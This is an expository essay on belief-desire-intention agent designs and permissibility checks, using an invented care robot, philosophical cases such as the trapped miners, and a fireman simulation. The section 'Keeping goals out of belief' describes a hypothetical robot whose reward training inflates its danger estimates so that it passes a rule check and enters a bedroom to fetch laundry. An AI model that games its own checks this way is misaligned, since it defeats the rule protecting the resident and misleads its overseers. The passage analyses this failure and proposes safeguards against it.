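# Rule-following agents that keep belief, goal and intended action apart before checking permissibility

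## What the design is and where it comes from

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Some designs for such agents keep three separate records: beliefs, which are what the agent treats as true when it decides; goals, which are the states of affairs it is trying to bring about; and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to and which supply its next step. Before the agent takes that step (its intended action), a separate procedure called the permissibility check uses all three records to determine whether the agent may proceed.

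The separate records of belief, goal and intended action come from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, in which philosophers and computer scientists worked out during the 1980s how to build an agent that plans. People who wanted such agents to follow rules added the permissibility check later. The usual alternative to this design is an end-to-end learned policy, a trained mapping from inputs to actions with no separately built store of beliefs, goals or rules.

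In an invented case, a care robot in a residential home hears a thud behind a closed bedroom door and believes that the occupant has fallen and is in danger. Its goal is for her to be safe, and its intended action is to enter the room. Its one rule is that it must not enter a bedroom without the occupant's consent unless she is in danger. She has not consented, but the robot believes she is in danger, so the check permits the action.

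Now suppose that the robot hears the same thud, then a voice grumbling about a dropped dictionary, and so believes that the occupant is fine. It still has the goal of keeping her safe and still intends to go in, but this time the check stops it. The check would stop it even if the voice came from a radio and the occupant was lying on the floor, because the check uses what the robot believes. If the robot keeps the same belief and goal but intends to knock and ask whether she needs anything, it may proceed, because the rule covers entering, not knocking.

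The goal is a harder case. The robot at the door might believe that the occupant has fallen, but be about to enter to collect the laundry. The literal wording permits this, since the exception mentions only danger. Whoever wrote the rule would probably object that she meant the exception for rescuers. If she rewrites it so that the robot may enter without consent only to help an occupant in danger, the laundry trip becomes forbidden and the rescue stays permitted, even though the robot's belief and movement are the same in both cases. A purpose, meaning the goal for which a particular action is done, changes the verdict only if the rule mentions purposes, and many rules don't.

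### Bratman's planning theory

The argument for giving intentions their own record comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who set out his planning theory in a 1987 book and condensed it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). The paper starts with a view Bratman rejects, which he calls a "glue theory". On this view, when someone raises an arm to signal for a cab, the intention is just a desire for the cab, a belief that raising an arm will get one, and the right causal link between that pair and the movement. The theory has more trouble with intentions about the future, such as Bratman's intention, during a weekend away, to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. There is no movement yet for the desire and belief to be linked to, although a defender can still reply that the intention is some complex of beliefs and desires.

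Intentions, however, must be consistent in a way that desires need not be. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that he can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but he cannot rationally *intend* both. An agent's intentions have to fit together into one plan that it could carry out in a world where its beliefs are true. Bratman calls this requirement strong consistency and derives it from the role of intentions in coordination.

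An agent can also have a belief without the matching intention, or an intention without the matching belief. The care robot may believe that its battery will run flat tonight without being committed to letting that happen, and the belief does not make it look for ways to drain the battery. Conversely, Bratman sees no inconsistency in a video-game player who intends to hit a difficult target while doubting that he will.

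Bratman gives two reasons why agents form intentions in advance instead of deciding everything at the moment of action. There is often too little time to deliberate at that moment, and agents have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. So they settle some questions early, in partial plans, and fill in the rest as they go. For example, a traveller who plans to fly on Sunday still has to work out how to reach the airport. His plans also limit the solutions he considers. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he has arranged to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He weighs speed and comfort against cost only for the admissible options, a cab or a bus after the meeting. Bratman calls this effect a "filter of admissibility". An option is inadmissible in this sense if it clashes with the agent's other plans, whether or not it is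 permitted.

For any of this to work, an intention has to resist reconsideration at least somewhat. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present information. Bratman thinks this comparison obscures the drawbacks of reconsidering, which takes time and can disrupt other plans that depend on the intention. So it is sometimes reasonable to act on an intention even if one would reasonably have dropped it after thinking again.

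Some philosophers deny that intentions are a distinct kind of state. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), Sinhababu addresses the facts on which Bratman relies (intentions control conduct, have inertia and feed into further reasoning) and argues that intentions are desire-belief pairs. A more radical position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Thompson, is that intending is not a mental state at all. On this view, to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it, however faintly. The encyclopedia's test case is someone who plans to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation.

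Very little of this matters to a designer, according to Cariani in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024). Even if intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, they play a different part in the architecture from mere desires, and that is reason enough to store them separately. This seems right for a permissibility check, which has to be applied to whichever of its many desires the agent is now going to act on. A record of commitments identifies that desire, whatever intentions turn out to be made of.

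One argument in the 1984 paper does have practical consequences. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but never both. Trying for both is sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. Yet he cannot rationally *intend* to hit both, and the two cases are symmetrical, so he intends neither hit in particular. If he then hits the first target by skill, he surely does so intentionally. An agent can therefore do something intentionally without having an intention that exactly matches it, and a check that searched only the intention record for "hit the first target" would find nothing. The check also has to read the goal and the planned steps.

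### The architecture of 1988

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a machine. Planning programs of the time made no allowance for the world changing while they planned, and decision theory ignored the time and computation an agent needs to make its calculations. If a real agent deliberates for too long, the facts change before it finishes. They proposed using the agent's existing plans to reduce the amount of thinking it still has to do.

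The design stores beliefs, desires, intentions structured into plans, and a library of recipes for action. New options come from a means-end reasoner, which proposes ways of filling in the agent's existing plans, and an opportunity analyzer, which proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings. A compatibility filter then tests whether the agent could carry out each option alongside its existing plans. Options that pass go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other and forms new intentions. The agent usually drops incompatible options without deliberating, but a filter override, which runs in parallel with the compatibility filter, encodes the conditions under which the agent should consider one anyway. When those conditions are met, the agent weighs the new option against the old intention, and may still keep the old one.

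Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a repair robot on her way to fix a dead video display with a replacement tube. On arrival she finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is incompatible with her plan to replace the tube, but the override makes her reconsider, and she saves an expensive part. In another version, she finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind and carries on with the one she brought. Even if the spare is a little better, the time she would spend comparing them may be worth more than the difference. Bratman and colleagues call Rosie cautious in the first case and bold in the second. They argue that no override gets the balance right every time, because tuning it to catch more of the worthwhile reconsiderations also makes it trigger more of the useless ones. Cariani adds that an override that predicted deliberation perfectly would make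 deliberation unnecessary.

The compatibility filter compares an option only with the agent's own plans and beliefs, so it differs from a permissibility check, although either can stop an option before the agent acts on it. Suppose the care robot plans to vacuum the bedroom at three, and believes that the occupant is resting there and has not agreed to a visit. Entering at three is compatible with the robot's plans, which require it, but the rule forbids it. The filter can also discard an option that no rule forbids. If the robot has committed to recharging until four, going to help after the thud clashes with its plans, and the filter discards that option unless the override keeps it.

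Giving the robot a standing intention never to enter without consent would make the filter block many forbidden entries, but not reliably. In this architecture the robot can reconsider an intention when a good enough opportunity turns up, so a rule stored as an intention holds only until breaking it looks worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues also accept a "leaky" filter that lets some incompatible options through, because its purpose is to save computation and a rough filter still saves some. In a permissibility check, such a leak would allow a forbidden act. Bratman does write of "norms of plan consistency" in *Rational Planning Agency*, but these are standards of rationality for how one's plans fit together, and a plan to commit burglary can meet all of them.

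### One pass through the BDI cycle

The first BDI architecture that anyone implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, according to Pollock's *Planning Agents*, which credits it to Georgeff and Lansky in 1987. PRS and its descendants gave plans a fixed format. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), describe it: each plan has an invocation condition (the event to which it responds), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body, which is a sequence of actions and subgoals. A subgoal needs a plan of its own, whose body may contain further subgoals, and so the plans in a library hang together in what programmers call a goal-plan tree. Under each goal sit the alternative plans for reaching it, of which the agent needs one. Under each plan sit its steps, of which the agent needs all. Part of the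 care robot's tree might look like this:

```
GOAL: the occupant is safe
  PLAN "go in"     context: the door is unlocked
      action: enter the room
      GOAL: a nurse knows what happened
          PLAN "call"     context: the network is up
          PLAN "fetch"    context: the network is down
  PLAN "ask"       context: the speaker works
      action: knock
      action: ask whether she needs help
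```

The agent does not normally invent these plans. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021) note in *Paradigms of Computational Agency* that plan creation lies outside the BDI model and is left to human planners or a separate planning program. The agent itself runs a loop, and for the robot at the door one pass goes roughly as follows.

1. It perceives: the microphone registers a thud, and the robot adds an event to its queue.
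2. It revises its beliefs. Something heavy has fallen, the occupant is in the room, and the robot concludes that she is in danger.
3. It generates a goal, that she be safe.
4. It selects a plan. An option generator lists every plan whose invocation condition matches the event and whose context condition the robot believes to hold. "Go in" and "ask" both qualify, and a deliberation step picks "go in".
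5. It commits itself, by adding "go in" to its intentions.
6. It acts, by executing the next step of the plan, which is to enter.
7. It reconsiders: it collects new events and drops any goal or intention that it has achieved or now believes impossible.

Real systems differ in how much they handle per cycle. In Jason, a widely used BDI language, the agent handles one event and executes one action per cycle, whereas the LISA architecture in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) handles several at once. The seventh step also does less than Bratman and colleagues intended. It drops what is finished or hopeless but doesn't test for options that are merely better. Cariani remarks that much of the later BDI work gave up the filter override, and that Wooldridge's textbook omits it on purpose.

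The cycle does not strictly need three separate records, either. Izzo and colleagues drop the distinction between goals and beliefs because either can trigger a plan, and this gives them a smaller model to verify. That is reasonable for engineering how an agent acts, but a permissibility check loses information unless the programmer marks the difference in another way. If the robot believes "the occupant is safe", the check at the bedroom door should give the opposite verdict from the one it gives when "the occupant is safe" is the robot's goal.

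The agents furthest from this design keep none of these records. Srinivasa and Deshmukh describe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. The model consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P_a(s,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a reward $R_a(s,s')$ for that transition. A policy maps states to actions, in the simplest case $\pi: S \to A$, and the agent tries to learn one that collects a lot of reward. A BDI agent also computes its actions from its inputs and stored state, so in a loose mathematical sense it has a policy too. But an end-to-end learned policy has no component designed to hold the current belief or goal, where a check could look it up.

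### Where the norms are missing

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something under stated conditions. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, break norms into parts, and the bedroom rule fits their scheme well enough. Its addressee is the robot, it becomes active when the robot has no consent, it lapses when the occupant consents or is in danger, its type is prohibition, and the state it regulates is the robot's being in the room. (Their scheme also has slots for rewards and punishments, which the bedroom rule leaves empty.)

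None of the seven steps above includes checking such a rule. The check is missing at step four, after the robot has listed the plans it could use and before it commits to one. "Go in" qualified because the door was unlocked, and it would still have qualified after the remark about the dictionary if the robot had kept the goal of making sure that she was safe. Dignum and colleagues point out that the standard account is "silent" on how the agent should rank its goals at this point, and that working systems handle this with numerical weights, utilities, preference orderings or reasoning about the plans themselves. These methods choose the best option without testing whether the agent may take it. When Viana and colleagues later surveyed the modelling languages that developers use to specify agents, they found that several still lacked norms, including FAML, a generic model meant to hold the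 concepts that different agent-design methods share.

A programmer can work around the gap by writing the norm into the plan, so that the context condition of "go in" becomes "the door is unlocked, and the occupant has consented or is in danger". This works for one rule and one plan, but Dignum and colleagues give two reasons against it as a general method. First, when a norm changes, someone has to find every plan that contains the old one. Second, an agent may deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms, and it can take those norms into account only if it represents norms explicitly.

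They propose posting an event to the agent's queue whenever a norm's condition comes true, so that the norm competes with everything else for the agent's attention, and letting the agent rank norms, obligations and goals when it deliberates. They explicitly reject using norms as a simple filter on goals, because an agent with such a filter would obey whenever it could, and they want obedience to be a decision. For example, an academic may have a norm of attending the weekly seminar and an obligation to make a telephone call at the same time today.

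Srinivasa and Deshmukh instead treat obligations and prohibitions as the boundaries of a permitted region. The agent uses its discretion inside that region but does not decide where the boundaries lie. This is closer to a permissibility check in the strict sense, which can happen at step four or at another point, such as before anyone runs the agent or just before commands reach the motors. The check may or may not cover effects that the agent foresees but does not intend.

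Whether an agent should weigh a rule against its goals or apply it as a hard filter probably depends on how well the rule is written. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a norm against deleting files, which an agent might sensibly break when a file contains a virus. The example seems to support weighing, but it also supports writing the virus exception into the norm. The bedroom rule already includes its exception, and a robot that could weigh the rest of the rule against its other goals would not protect the occupant much. When nobody has foreseen the exceptions, a hard filter will sometimes keep the robot out of a room that everyone would have wanted it to enter.

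## Belief: what the agent takes to be true

Before it enters, the robot at the bedroom door uses its beliefs to decide whether the exception to the bedroom rule applies and to predict what its action will do. If it believes that the occupant has fallen and is lying against the door, the exception applies because she is in danger, and the robot may enter. But the same belief should lead it to expect that pushing the door open will hurt her, so a rule against injuring residents counts against entering.

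Some agents calculate their predictions. For their LISA architecture, Izzo and colleagues translate the agent's program and a model of its surroundings into input for PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities in such models. When an event triggers more than one plan, the agent can use PRISM to predict the likely results of each. These predictions depend on probabilities the designer supplied, such as how often an action succeeds, so they can be wrong, like any other belief.

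### Percepts, beliefs and facts

A percept is whatever a sensor delivers, here a thud in the microphone. "The occupant has fallen" is a belief that the robot infers from the thud. Whether she is on the floor is a fact, and the robot can learn it only through more percepts. The microphone may miss a real fall, or the robot may hear a dictionary fall and mistake it for a person. Anyone repairing the robot needs to know which error occurred, because a better microphone won't correct the second one.

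Izzo and colleagues sort an agent's beliefs by origin. Some come from sensors, some are feedback on whether an action succeeded, and some are "mental notes", which the agent writes through an action in one of its plans. They need the distinction to model the agent accurately, but it also matters for permissibility. If a careless programmer wrote a laundry plan that starts by adding the note "the occupant is in danger", a check that ignored the origin of beliefs would let the robot in. The check should probably accept that belief only when a sensor reading supports it.

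### Ten miners

If the robot mistakes a radio for the occupant and stays out while she is lying on the floor, the check has still worked as designed. Moral philosophers disagree about what would make staying out permissible. On the fact-relative view, permissibility depends on all the facts, known and unknown, while on the evidence-relative view it depends on the evidence available to the agent. In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) also distinguishes a belief-relative view, on which only the agent's actual beliefs count. He sets it aside, partly because an agent could then escape a duty by failing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence.

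The fact-relative view handles some cases well enough. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* describes Chen, who flips a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. A defender of the view can say that Chen acts wrongly but deserves no blame, much as someone who takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake wrongs the owner without deserving indignation.

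The miners case is harder for this view. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and flood water is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the lowest miner. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither. At even odds, an average of five miners die if the rescuers guess, compared with one if they block neither. Blocking a shaft leads to fewer deaths on average only when the rescuers are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

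On the fact-relative view, however, it is wrong to block neither shaft, since blocking the one with the miners in it would save one more life. G. E. Moore defended the view by arguing that people may be justified in saying they ought to do something if it is very probably the best option. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this defence does not apply to the rescuers, who know for certain that blocking neither is not the best option on the facts. They also doubt the defence in ordinary cases. A driver ought not to speed through a blind country junction, even though there is very probably no car coming and speeding through is therefore very probably best. Speeding through might be fine if the hazard were a mud puddle, even with the same odds and the same ranking of outcomes, because the worst outcome would be much less bad, which the ranking does not show.

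Graham answers that a fact-relative theory can evaluate the possible outcomes and a decision theory can then choose among the options. A selfish person who accepts that only pleasure and pain affect well-being does something similar when she bets on her own future. The moral theory then doesn't guide the agent by itself, but Graham points out that no theory does, since even an evidence-relative one needs deductive logic before anyone can apply it. This seems enough to answer the charge that the fact-relative view is useless. Awkwardly, though, the rescuers who use the theory sensibly block neither shaft, which the theory classes as wrong.

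Kiesewetter supports this point with an example from Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill knows that giving A is not the best choice on the facts. If she accepts the fact-relative view, and if rational people intend to do what they think they ought, she must intend not to give A, which leaves her with an even chance of killing the patient. Philip Fox goes further and argues that, if the fact-relative view were true, no normative theory could ever correctly guide action. Graham defends the view only with qualifications, and allows that wrongness may depend partly on the facts and partly on the agent's perspective.

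Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, considers how we judge acts in hindsight. If the rescuers guess that the miners are in shaft A and all ten survive, guessing was still wrong because it was an irresponsible risk. Yet Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite doing his best to avoid both, concludes that he acted wrongly once he learns the facts. Andrić grants that Oedipus seems to count against the evidence-relative view and does not resolve the tension.

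Kolodny and MacFarlane object to resolving this by giving "ought" two senses, one for the facts and one for the evidence, because advice would then make no sense. If a rescuer says "we ought to block neither" and someone who knows where the miners are replies "no, you ought to block A", they disagree, which they couldn't do if each were using "ought" in a different sense. Kolodny and MacFarlane also imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but can see from the way the water is moving that blocking A is now the option that guarantees nine survivors. Her advice is based on more than the rescuers' evidence but less than all the facts, so it would need a third sense.

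Advice is also a problem for the evidence-relative view. The adviser who knows where the miners are seems right about what the rescuers ought to do, although their evidence when she speaks favours blocking neither shaft. Kiesewetter replies that the relevant evidence is what the rescuers have when they act, and by then she will have told them. If she is out of earshot, he accepts that they ought to block neither. If they distrust her for no good reason, they are ignoring evidence they have, and they ought to follow her advice. If they have good reason to distrust her, following it would be reckless. These verdicts seem right, and the reply keeps a single sense of "ought" for the adviser and the rescuers.

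The sentences "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and "if the miners are in B, we ought to block B", together with the fact that the miners are in one or the other, seem to imply that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by giving up modus ponens, the inference from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, for conditionals of this kind. Caso (2025) is still working on the logic of such sentences in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*. *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* extends the case against letting the facts settle what to do. It argues that the rescuers ought, on the facts, to block a particular shaft, so they ought to block *a* shaft, and they can know this, yet they still shouldn't block one. The argument assumes that an obligation to do something specific implies an obligation to do the vaguer thing it involves.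 A blog reply, *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), rejects that assumption because blocking "a shaft" might kill everyone.

A BDI agent avoids the logical puzzle largely as a side effect of basing its plans on its beliefs. The rule "if the miners are in A, block A" works in practice as "if you believe the miners are in A, block A". An agent that doesn't know where the miners are triggers neither this rule nor the matching one for B, so the programmer has to write another rule for that case.

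A check that runs before the agent acts can give only an evidence-relative answer, because it cannot use facts that the agent has no evidence for. The same limit applies to the circumstances that a maxim mentions and to any proof that the agent keeps its rules. The fact-relative standard is still useful afterwards. The robot that mistook the radio for the occupant broke no rule relative to its evidence, but its hearing still needs to be improved. However, the check uses the agent's beliefs, so its verdicts are evidence-relative only as long as those beliefs follow the evidence.

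### What rounding loses

Evidence usually supports a belief to some degree. Suppose that after the thud the robot puts the chance of a fall at 0.3. Let a needless entry cost 1 in lost privacy and an ignored fall cost 20. The robot could also call out before doing anything else. The answer, or the silence, will reveal the truth, but if she has fallen the delay costs 2. (All these numbers are invented.)

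| Action | Cost if she has fallen (0.3) | Cost if she is fine (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Enter | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Call out first | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Calling out is the best choice by a small margin, but a robot that knew she had fallen would never choose it. In that respect, it is like blocking neither shaft.

If the robot rounds its beliefs to true or false before the permissibility check, a cut-off of 0.5 turns a 0.3 probability that she has fallen into "she is fine". Staying out and calling out then both appear to carry no loss, so the robot has no reason to prefer calling out. But staying out has an expected loss of 6, ten times that of calling out. A more cautious designer might round 0.3 up to "she has fallen". Entering then appears to carry no loss and calling out a loss of 2, so the robot enters. This is a much smaller mistake, but the robot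 again has no reason to call out, because it is already certain whether she has fallen.

If $p$ is the chance of a fall, the expected cost is $1-p$ for entering, $20p$ for staying out and $2p$ for calling out. Calling out is best when $p$ is above zero and below $1/3$, and entering is best above that. Without a speaker, the robot should enter once $p$ passes $1/21$ (about 0.05). Both cut-offs are below 0.5, and each depends on the costs and on what else the robot can do. For the rescuers at the mine, the cut-off is 0.9. A rescuer who is 60% sure of shaft A but treats this as certainty will block A expecting to save everyone, although on average four miners will die.

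The rule itself can still be a hard filter instead of a matter of weighing. For example, the bedroom rule could allow entry without consent when the chance of danger is at least $1/3$. The check would then turn the probability into a yes or no for the particular action being considered. If an earlier module has already rounded the probability to a yes or no, neither this check nor another rule with a different cut-off can recover the original number.

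### Uncertain facts and uncertain norms

An agent can also be unsure how much a norm matters. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, presents n-BDI, a graded BDI architecture that handles both kinds of uncertainty. Every belief, desire and intention in it has a number between 0 and 1. The architecture also has one store for the norms in force and another for the norms that currently apply. In the paper's example, a fireman searching a burning building has one norm, that he must abort a rescue when it becomes too risky.

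He hears about the norm from three experts, who rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. He gives less weight to an expert whose rating is far from the others, so the weights come out at 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675 and the weighted average at 0.64. He then multiplies this by his degree of belief that the rescue is risky (0.5) and that he is acting as a fireman (1):

$$0.64 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.32$$

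The result is the norm's relevance. Here belief does its first job, of deciding whether the norm applies.

To decide whether to comply, the fireman needs predictions. He believes that he has a 0.5 chance of surviving if he aborts and a 0.25 chance of saving one more victim if he carries on. He values his own life and the victims' lives at 1 each, and aborting as such at 0. His willingness to comply is the average value of the consequences of obeying, weighted by their probabilities, minus the same average for disobeying:

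$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1}{1 + 0.5} - \frac{1 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1}{1 + 0.25} \approx 0.13$$

This is above the example's compliance threshold of 0.05. The fireman therefore forms a desire to abort, with strength $0.32 \times 0.13 \approx 0.04$, and since he has a plan for leaving, he leaves.

Multiplying a norm's importance by its probability of applying loses information. A norm of importance 0.64 that has an even chance of applying gets a relevance of 0.32, and so does a norm of importance 0.32 that certainly applies. The agent might do well to find out more about whether the first norm applies, but it already knows that the second does. When checking permissibility, the agent would do better to keep the two numbers separate until it has decided whether to gather more information.

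The verdict of the n-BDI procedure depends on what the agent wants, so the procedure is not quite a permissibility check. If the fireman valued his own life at 0.5, his willingness would drop just below zero and he would ignore the norm, even with the same beliefs. The architecture also has no norms that grant permissions or exceptions. It allows anything that no norm covers. A programmer could still fit the bedroom rule into it by making the prohibition apply when the occupant has not consented and is not in danger. After the thud, the robot would believe to degree 0.7 that this condition holds.

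Criado and colleagues tested the fireman in a building simulated as a grid, where a new fire breaks out at every step. They compared an n-BDI fireman with one who ignores the norm and one who aborts whenever more than 31% of the neighbouring squares are burning, the cut-off that had worked best in trial runs. The success score combines the other two columns, and victim survival is measured relative to the average number of victims saved by the fireman who ignores the norm.

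| Fireman | Victim survival | Fireman survival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed risk cut-off | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| n-BDI, values both equally | 87.83% | 76.8% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, values himself more | 84.22% | 79.8% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, values victims more | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The best n-BDI fireman beats the fireman with a fixed cut-off by 3.6 points. Criado and colleagues call the improvement small and attribute this to having only one fireman in the building. The improvement is also hard to attribute to graded belief, because the n-BDI fireman considers his distance from the door and the victims, while the fireman with the cut-off considers only the flames next to him. This extra information could explain the difference. Every fireman sees those flames without error, so the simulation doesn't test how the architecture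 handles unreliable sensors.

### Keeping goals out of belief

All these calculations assume that the probabilities follow the evidence. Suppose a neural network estimates the chance that the occupant is in danger, and the check lets the robot in when the estimate reaches $1/3$. Engineers train the whole robot on how much laundry it collects. When the network outputs 0.3, the robot stays in the corridor and collects nothing. When it outputs 0.4 on the same sounds, the robot goes in, fetches the laundry and earns a reward. Training by reward strengthens whatever preceded the reward, so even if the network has no desires and no intent to deceive, its estimates should drift upwards, at least on days when there is laundry to fetch.

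The check would then apply the rule correctly to a belief that no longer follows the evidence. Kiesewetter objected that the belief-relative view lets an agent escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth, and this robot would escape a prohibition in a similar way, by believing something false that makes the action permissible. Penalising needless entries would reduce the drift but wouldn't make the estimates accurate, because the network would still learn whichever number gets the most profitable action past the check, and that number may not be the probability of a fall.

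The obvious remedy is to keep goals from influencing beliefs. Engineers can train the network only on whether someone had really fallen, withhold the current task from its inputs, and freeze it before they train anything else for task success. The order of processing in n-BDI provides part of this protection, because the agent revises its beliefs from new perceptions before it deliberates about its desires. But Criado and colleagues don't specify how percepts become beliefs, which is the step a trained network would perform.

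The argument for the shield is a deduction from how training by reward works. The n-BDI simulation isn't evidence for or against it, since the fireman doesn't learn from reward. Engineers could measure how far the estimates drift in a real robot by playing the trained network the same recordings with and without laundry waiting. If its estimates differed, the goal would be affecting the belief.

An agent needs goals to know what to look for. The robot can't attend to every sound in the building, and it listens at this door because its goal is to keep the occupant safe. Even calling out was the best choice only because an ignored fall would be so bad. The shield therefore has to let goals determine what the agent investigates, but not what it concludes.

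In practice, belief and goal are harder to separate than that suggests. Suppose a robot has the goal of getting the laundry and starts with a belief of 0.1 that the occupant has fallen. It listens at the door until its belief reaches $1/3$ or there is nothing more to hear, and enters if the belief reaches $1/3$. If it updates correctly, its final belief averages 0.1 over many evenings, so it can reach $1/3$ on at most three evenings in ten. On about two of those three, the occupant will be fine. Each entry is defensible on the evidence at that moment, but she gets more needless visits than she would from a robot that listened for a fixed minute. If the robot also discarded sounds that suggested she was fine, its updating would be wrong too. The goal therefore has to be kept from influencing how long the robot listens and the record of what it heard, as well as the network that makes the estimate.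 The simplest way to do this is to let the permissibility check, which does not serve the laundry goal, decide how long the robot listens.

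## Intended action: plans, side effects and descriptions

The robot at the bedroom door could submit only its next step to the permissibility check, its whole plan, or the plan together with the effects it predicts. The choice matters because the same behaviour can pass in one form and fail in another. The wording of the submission also matters, because a rule about entering bedrooms applies only if the check can classify the robot's movement as entering a bedroom.

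### Steps, plans and predicted effects

Checking one step at a time can permit a forbidden course of action. Suppose the care home has a rule that the robot must not leave a resident alone outdoors. The robot wheels a resident into the garden and then drives back to its charger, as it does every evening. Each step is allowed on its own, but together they break the rule. A check that also uses the robot's belief about where the resident is will stop the drive to the charger, but by then the battery may be too low to take her back inside. A check on the whole plan would have made the robot charge first.

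Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe an agent that judges whole plans. The agent plans the response to an earthquake, and one of its norms forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks. Detecting shocks is harmless and building a shelter is part of one of the agent's goals, so only the order and timing of the two actions violate the norm. The agent penalizes violations instead of ruling them out. The penalty here is 5 units and a finished survivors' camp is worth 18, so the agent can gain by breaking the norm. A stricter check could use the same representation to reject every plan that contains the forbidden sequence.

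A BDI agent rarely has a whole plan to judge, because it fills in its plans as it goes. The robot's "go in" plan contains the subgoal that a nurse knows what happened, and the robot will choose later between calling a nurse and fetching one. If another rule forbids leaving a fallen resident alone, calling is allowed and fetching is not. If "go in" is approved only when every possible completion is allowed, the robot will have to stay out, and nobody will reach the occupant. If one allowed completion is enough, the robot can go in but may then find that the network is down and it cannot call. It is probably best to approve "go in" with the "fetch" option removed, and to check again at the subgoal. Listing all the completions in advance also soon becomes impractical, since a plan with ten subgoals and two ways of reaching each has 1,024 of them.

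Even a complete plan leaves out most of what it will cause. For example, "push the door" doesn't include the injury to an occupant lying against it. The check can take the injury into account only if someone derives it from the robot's beliefs and submits it with the plan. Whether the robot is trying to cause the injury or merely expects it also matters, because some rules treat the two differently, as does the doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy.

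### The dentist's patient

An intended effect is one that the agent aims at, for its own sake or as a means to something else. A foreseen effect is one that the agent believes its action will have, whether or not it aims at that effect. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) illustrates the difference with an example from earlier work by Cohen and Levesque. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and is certain that it will hurt, foresees the pain but doesn't intend it.

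Bratman's account of intention supplies a test for this. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists three marks of intention drawn from his 1987 book. An agent with an intention must determine how to carry it out, and rules out other intentions that conflict with it. The agent also tracks whether its attempt has worked and is disposed to try again if it hasn't.

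The filling has all three marks, because the patient finds a dentist, turns down a lunch at the same hour, and goes back if the filling falls out. These marks are missing from the pain. She doesn't look for a dentist who will hurt her, she can take a painkiller without upsetting her plans, and she doesn't ask the dentist to repeat the work if it was painless.

A designer could apply the same test to a BDI agent. If the robot intends to hurt the occupant, its goal-plan tree should contain plans for doing so, and its compatibility filter should reject options that would spare her. Retrying is the most telling mark of intention. If the robot opens the door without touching her, then backs up and pushes again until it does, it intended to hurt her even if its records list the injury as a side effect. An auditor can therefore use these marks to check the agent's own labels, but may have to run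 the agent in situations where the expected effect doesn't occur.

### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out to capture Bratman's three marks in logic, and to show how an agent can avoid intending every side effect it foresees. They build intention out of belief, choice and time. The central notion is a persistent goal, which Creel and colleagues write, for an agent $x$ and a condition $p$, essentially as follows:

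$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv\;& \text{CHOOSE}(x,\ \text{LATER}\ p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\\
&\wedge\ \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x,\ \text{LATER}\ p)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent has a persistent goal that $p$ if it chooses that $p$ be true later, believes that $p$ isn't true yet, and keeps that choice at least until it believes either that $p$ has come true or that it never will. The agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it.

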